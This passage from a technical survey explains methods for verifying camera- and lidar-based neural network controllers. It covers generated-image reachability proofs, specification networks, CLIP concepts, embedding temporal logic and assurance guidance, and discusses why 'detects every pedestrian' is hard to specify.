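*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) preserves this link by analysing the aircraft's motion together with the two networks. It also combines several time steps into one analysis, so the program rounds the result to whole cells less often. The aircraft provably settles near the centre line if it starts within 10 metres of it with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The final set has 240 cells, compared with 661 under the earlier method.

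They then tried a harder case, a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle. The program divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With a controller that had convolutional layers, the car crashed in simulations starting from 3,463 cells. The table shows how many of the remaining cells the verifier proved safe.

| Time steps analysed together | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
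|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |

When it analysed one time step at a time, the verifier could not prove even that a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle was safe. At 0.3 metres per second, the car moves 1.5 centimetres in a 0.05-second step, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. Some of the car's possible positions after a step lie in the next cell, so the verifier treats that whole cell as reachable. Repeating this extends the reachable positions by one cell per step until they include a collision with the obstacle.

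Longer steps between control actions can make a controller much easier to verify but slightly less safe. When Cai and colleagues let the controller act 5 times per second instead of 20, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of cells that led to crashes in simulation rose by 4.4%.

### One image per state

Latent variables can make the set of generated images much larger than the set a camera would record. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these variables in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so their model generates exactly one image for each state. They train it to be most accurate for the pixels that influence the controller and to produce images that lead to the same command as the real ones.

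In four simulated tasks, including braking in CARLA, the model's error in the controller's command was 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than a cGAN's, and its range for the formula's numerical score was 1.9 to 69 times narrower. A negative score means that the system violates the requirement.

Part of this improvement comes from covering fewer images. With one image per state, a vehicle 6 metres ahead always has the same colour and lighting, so the proof doesn't cover any variation in appearance. The latent variables of a cGAN cover some variation, but nobody can say exactly which.

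Even without such variation, the car in the braking task did not move exactly as it did with images from the simulator's camera. The average difference was 4.45% of the range of the state variables, or about 45 centimetres for a distance range of 10 metres. A car proven to stop 20 centimetres before the obstacle might therefore still hit it with the original camera. An engineer could require a larger gap in the proof, but the average difference isn't enough to determine how large it has to be.

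### Generated images and real sensors

A closed-loop proof of this kind doesn't show that the generator can produce the images the real camera will capture, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with a cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. For example, a generator trained on dry taxiways may never produce a snowy one. If the state contains only the car's speed and its distance to a stopped vehicle, the proof also doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind that vehicle, unless the generator produces such images.

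*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a difference between the sensor model and the real sensor caused crashes. Ivanov and others had trained controllers for a small racing car that navigates by lidar, and verified that the controllers were safe in a simulated environment. In a similar real environment, the car crashed several times. Metallic and other reflective surfaces deflected some of the lidar rays, so the controller received measurements that looked like gaps in the walls. Covering these surfaces greatly reduced the number of crashes.

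Waite and colleagues add a model of this fault to the ideal lidar model. For each position of the car, a classifier trained on real scans predicts which of the 21 rays are deflected, and the model sets those rays to the maximum range. They use a classifier because a generative network is continuous, so it could not jump from the distance of the wall to the maximum range without also producing the values in between. The verifier would have to consider those values too.

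They then verified that the car drives safely under this noise if another network first repairs the scans. The result covers the reflections that the classifier learned from the recordings, so a track with different surfaces would need new recordings and a new proof.

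## Can "detects every pedestrian" be specified at all?

The proofs described so far all use a substitute for correctness. A local robustness proof covers small changes to one photograph, and a perception contract limits the error in an estimated distance. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, a verifier would need a definition of the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one in terms of pixels.

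Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a formal definition of what an object looks like in an image would make machine learning unnecessary. For example, a formula for "this image contains a stop sign" would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. Anyone who had this formula could program a detector directly from it.

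A formula for pedestrians could also be turned into a detector. Suppose a program could decide whether a given box in an image contains a pedestrian. A 448 by 448 pixel image has about 10 billion possible boxes, and running the program on all of them would find every pedestrian. This detector would be far too slow for a car, so engineers would still train a fast network, and they could use the slow program to verify it. The argument therefore shows that a specification over pixels is at least as hard to write as a perfect, slow detector, but not that it is impossible or would be useless.

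Pixels also don't always determine whether a pedestrian is present. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same image as a real pedestrian, so no function of a single image is right in both cases. A pedestrian behind a parked van may not appear in the image. "Every pedestrian" therefore needs conditions that describe the scene, not the image, such as a maximum distance and a minimum visible share of the body.

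### Specifications that avoid the definition

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) are more cautious than Xie and colleagues. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, they call it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a network that mimics human perception, and they survey the kinds of properties engineers can specify instead. The table applies the most relevant kinds to a detector.

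| Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|
| System-level | A moving car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles |
| Input-output robustness | Small pixel changes don't change the answer |
| Semantic invariance | Moving or scaling a car in the image doesn't change the answer "car" |
| Monotonicity | Removing haze never lowers a pedestrian's score |
| Distributional assumption | The images come from a stated distribution of scenes |
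| Semantic robustness | Similar scenes produce similar detections |

For this reason, *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, uses the system-level specifications discussed in the previous section.

Robustness, invariance and monotonicity compare the network's outputs on related images, so they can be specified without defining a pedestrian. However, a network that never reports anything satisfies all three, just as an empty object stream satisfies many of the consistency formulas for video.

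A robustness requirement also becomes useless if it has to hold for all images. Suppose a detector must give the same answer for any two images that differ by at most one brightness level per pixel. A photograph of a pedestrian can be turned into a photograph of an empty street in 255 steps of this size. The answer can't change at any step, so both photographs must get the same answer. Only a detector that gives one answer for all images can meet this requirement. Seshia and colleagues require only similar outputs, which lets a confidence score change gradually, but the decision whether to report a box still has to change at some step. Proofs that cover only small changes to individual photographs avoid this problem.

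Semantic robustness starts from a description s of the scene, which lists the road users and their properties. A function R renders the scene as an image:

∀s ∀s′. s ≈ s′ → f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The same idea allows a direct requirement:

∀s. (s has a pedestrian within 30 metres, at least half visible) → f(R(s)) contains a matching box

This specifies "detects every pedestrian" formally, but it defines a pedestrian as any figure the renderer can draw. A proof would have the same gaps as the closed-loop proofs with generated images in the previous section.

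The renderer in those proofs was also a learned model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) cites evidence that failures found in world models, one type of learned renderer, can transfer to real systems. An engineer can test such a failure on the real system, but no single test can confirm that a proof transfers.

### People as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human judgement in place of a definition. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's answers either. They turn this into two requirements for each type of change, such as frost or blur:

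- **Correctness preservation:** the network must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals.
- **Prediction preservation:** the network must keep its original answer on the changed images at least as often as it does on images with almost no change. This requires no labels.

Both requirements apply up to a maximum amount of visible change. Hu and colleagues measure this change as 1 − VIF. VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing formula for perceived image quality that equals 1 when an image is as good as the original. They count the change as 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the image.

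They determined the maximum in an experiment with about 2,000 online participants. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then had to choose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight types of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images and collected five answers per image. They grouped the pairs by amount of change, smoothed the results and used a binomial test to find where people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For prediction preservation, they looked for a drop in how often people kept their answer. Some of the resulting limits for everyday photographs were:

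| Type of change | Limit for correctness | Limit for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.)

The limits depend on the images as well as the type of change. The correctness limit for frost was 0.84 on these photographs but 0.61 on a dataset with much lower resolution. Hu and colleagues expect limits to carry over between road scenes from the same area if the cameras have the same resolution and image quality. A car maker would have to run a new experiment for pedestrians.

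None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The paper attributes this to training data that didn't cover the range of changes people tolerate, but the test was also very strict. With added noise, the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The test adds a margin for sampling error, which was about one percentage point here, so ResNet50 would have needed over 100% accuracy on the noisy images to pass. Larger batches of test images would reduce the margin.

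The requirements are lenient in other respects. They concern averages, so a network may miss a frost-covered pedestrian whom everyone can see if it gains a correct answer on another image. They are also relative to the network's performance on the original images. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 satisfies correctness preservation because it is right on a third of the images both before and after a change in brightness.

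The method provides statistical evidence, not a proof. Anyone relying on it has to trust the participants, the quality formula and the artificial frost, but not a second neural network. Hu and colleagues say that the requirements also apply to detectors, with average precision in place of accuracy, but they tested only classifiers. Drivers can often look for longer than the 200-millisecond limit and would probably tolerate larger changes, which would make the requirement stricter.

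### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues let another neural network decide what is in the image. They call it a specification network, g, and relate it to the network under test, f. If f controls a car and g recognises stop signs, the requirement is

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first pair of braces contains the assumption that both networks receive the same image. The middle part runs the networks, and the last pair of braces contains the condition their outputs must satisfy. For a detector, that condition could be "if g finds a pedestrian, f reports a box".

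Xie and colleagues needed only small changes to the verifier Marabou to handle both networks in one query. The query can cover every possible image instead of only those near one photograph. In their main theorem as printed, f meets the requirement if a counterexample exists, but the surrounding text shows that they mean the opposite.

The experiments used very small networks. For traffic signs, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, f had 36 hidden neurons and g had 15. The property was that f recognises a given sign whenever g does. Marabou proved it for all ten signs tested, with five pairs of networks for each. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out.

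Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the proofs for traffic signs. It would still be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed on every possible image, including random noise. Another possible explanation is that some of the specification networks never output "yes", which would make the property vacuously true. The paper gives no accuracy figures for them that would rule this out.

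A proof of this kind means that f finds every pedestrian that g finds and repeats all of g's false alarms. If g finds 95% of pedestrians, the proof does not establish whether f finds the other 5%. The specification network g should therefore be more reliable than the detector f, yet small enough for a verifier to analyse, and smaller networks are usually less accurate.

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data and with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. If f and g each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if both datasets contain few wheelchair users, both networks may miss the same people, and the comparison won't reveal those misses.

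A specification network can also limit the proof to familiar images. Xie and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. This made the counterexamples more useful, because they resembled digits instead of random noise. But if the autoencoder reconstructs a pedestrian with an umbrella badly, the proof excludes her without warning.

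Users must now trust the learned specification network instead of the learned model being verified. This can still be worthwhile if many developers use the same well-tested specification network. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish reference networks.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) want engineers to write requirements in ordinary words. They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, which converts both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The embedding of a truck picture should point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the text "an image of a truck".

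In their language, Con_spec, one concept can be stronger than another in an image. A typical requirement for an image classifier is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

If the network classifies an image as a truck, the concept "wheels" should be stronger in that image than the concept "ears". The method represents "wheels" as a direction, which it computes by averaging CLIP's embeddings of several captions that mention wheels. The concept's strength in an image is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's embedding, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

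CLIP's image encoder is a large neural network, so it would be hard to verify. To avoid analysing it, Mangal and colleagues split the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation z, and a head, which turns z into a class. They then learn a simple map, Mz + d, that converts z into an approximation of CLIP's embedding of the same image. The verifier can start from z and check the head and the map, without analysing either encoder. Mangal and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a classifier with ten classes.

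This greatly reduces the computation needed for verification, but the proof no longer starts from the pixels. If the classifier's encoder gives a pedestrian in dark clothing the same representation as an empty road, the concept "pedestrian" will be weak, because the method calculates it from that representation. A requirement such as "if there is a pedestrian, report one" would then not apply, and the network would pass. The check can show that a network's output is consistent with its representation, but not that the representation includes everything in front of the camera.

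Con_spec's definition of "contains a concept" is also relative. An image contains a pedestrian if that concept is stronger than the other concepts on a list, normally ones irrelevant to the image. For an image of an empty road, the strengths might be 0.21 for "pedestrian", 0.19 for "sofa" and 0.18 for "fish", and the image would count as containing a pedestrian. Con_spec also cannot require a box for each of two pedestrians, because its concepts describe the whole image.

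This approach requires trusting CLIP, the choice of captions and the learned map. The proof takes the concept strengths as given, so the argument depends heavily on Mangal and colleagues' statistical check that those strengths match human understanding.

### Temporal logic over embeddings

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) replaces words with reference images. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a basic statement by a set of reference images, a distance measure and a threshold ε. The current camera image satisfies the statement if its embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image:

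min over reference images r of distance(z, z_r) ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current image and z_r that of the reference image. "Not", "and" and "until" combine such statements, and "always" and "eventually" follow from these as in other temporal logics. For example, with a threshold of 0.409 and distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 in four consecutive frames, "always close to the reference" fails at the fourth frame.

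The threshold determines what the statement means, and Kapoor and colleagues set it from labelled recordings in two ways. One maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The other uses conformal prediction to limit missed detections. For each calibration run, the program finds the largest distance among the frames in which the statement is actually true. It then picks the threshold from these distances by rank, as in the section on full-size detectors.

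If the permitted failure rate is 10%, the monitor has at least a 90% probability of recognising every true frame in a new run from the same source. The guarantee covers the whole run because each run counts as one example, as in the approach suggested for trackers.

Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL on robots, not on pedestrians. In a simulated navigation task, the conformal threshold raised the share of frames in which the monitor correctly recognised the goal from 83% to 93%, but precision fell from 87% to 79%. For an obstacle zone, recall fell from 94% to 92%. In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.817 with the F1 threshold, compared with 0.790 for the best competing method. With the conformal threshold, which provides the guarantee, ETL scored 0.789 and no longer led.

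ETL scored 0.813 on recordings of real robot arms, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024. ETL recognised the correct order of steps in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, different steps had similar embeddings.

The same problem could be severe for pedestrians. An embedding describes the whole image, so a reference photograph of a pedestrian may be closer to an image of the same street empty than to an image of a pedestrian in another street. A threshold high enough to catch every pedestrian would then also raise an alarm on empty streets.

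An ETL statement is in effect a simple detector with one adjustable number, and monitoring one recording with it proves nothing about others. But its conformal guarantee depends less on a learned model than proofs with specification networks or CLIP do. The guarantee holds for any encoder, because a poor encoder raises the threshold and causes more false alarms, but doesn't cause more missed frames than permitted. It still relies on the human labels being correct and the calibration runs being similar to later use.

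### Assurance guidance and operating conditions

Assurance guidance for learned components doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to describe the conditions a component is designed for, called its operational design domain, as parameters with ranges. They also have to show that their data represent these conditions. Under the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, developers derive performance and robustness requirements for the learned component from the safety requirements of the whole system. They then test whether the component meets them, using data that the development team hasn't seen. Formal verification can supplement these tests.

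In a 2023 report on learning assurance, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods using, as their main example, a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from condition measurements. Engineers can specify useful properties of such a network directly, for instance that the estimate must not rise when signs of wear increase. Individual pixels have no comparable meaning, so few such requirements carry over to networks that process camera images.

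A formal specification can also include operating conditions. Seshia and colleagues suggest describing them with probabilistic programs, which generate random scenes according to stated rules. A program might place between zero and five pedestrians on a crossing and choose the time of day at random. This makes the assumed distribution explicit, so others can compare it with real traffic.

Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision, to decide which conditions to include. They judged 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to changes in single images. They then examined 50 transformations from existing software and found that 45 corresponded to a hazard on the list. Of these, 31 could be varied continuously, and they selected eight for the experiment. All eight alter the quality of the whole image rather than what the object in it looks like.
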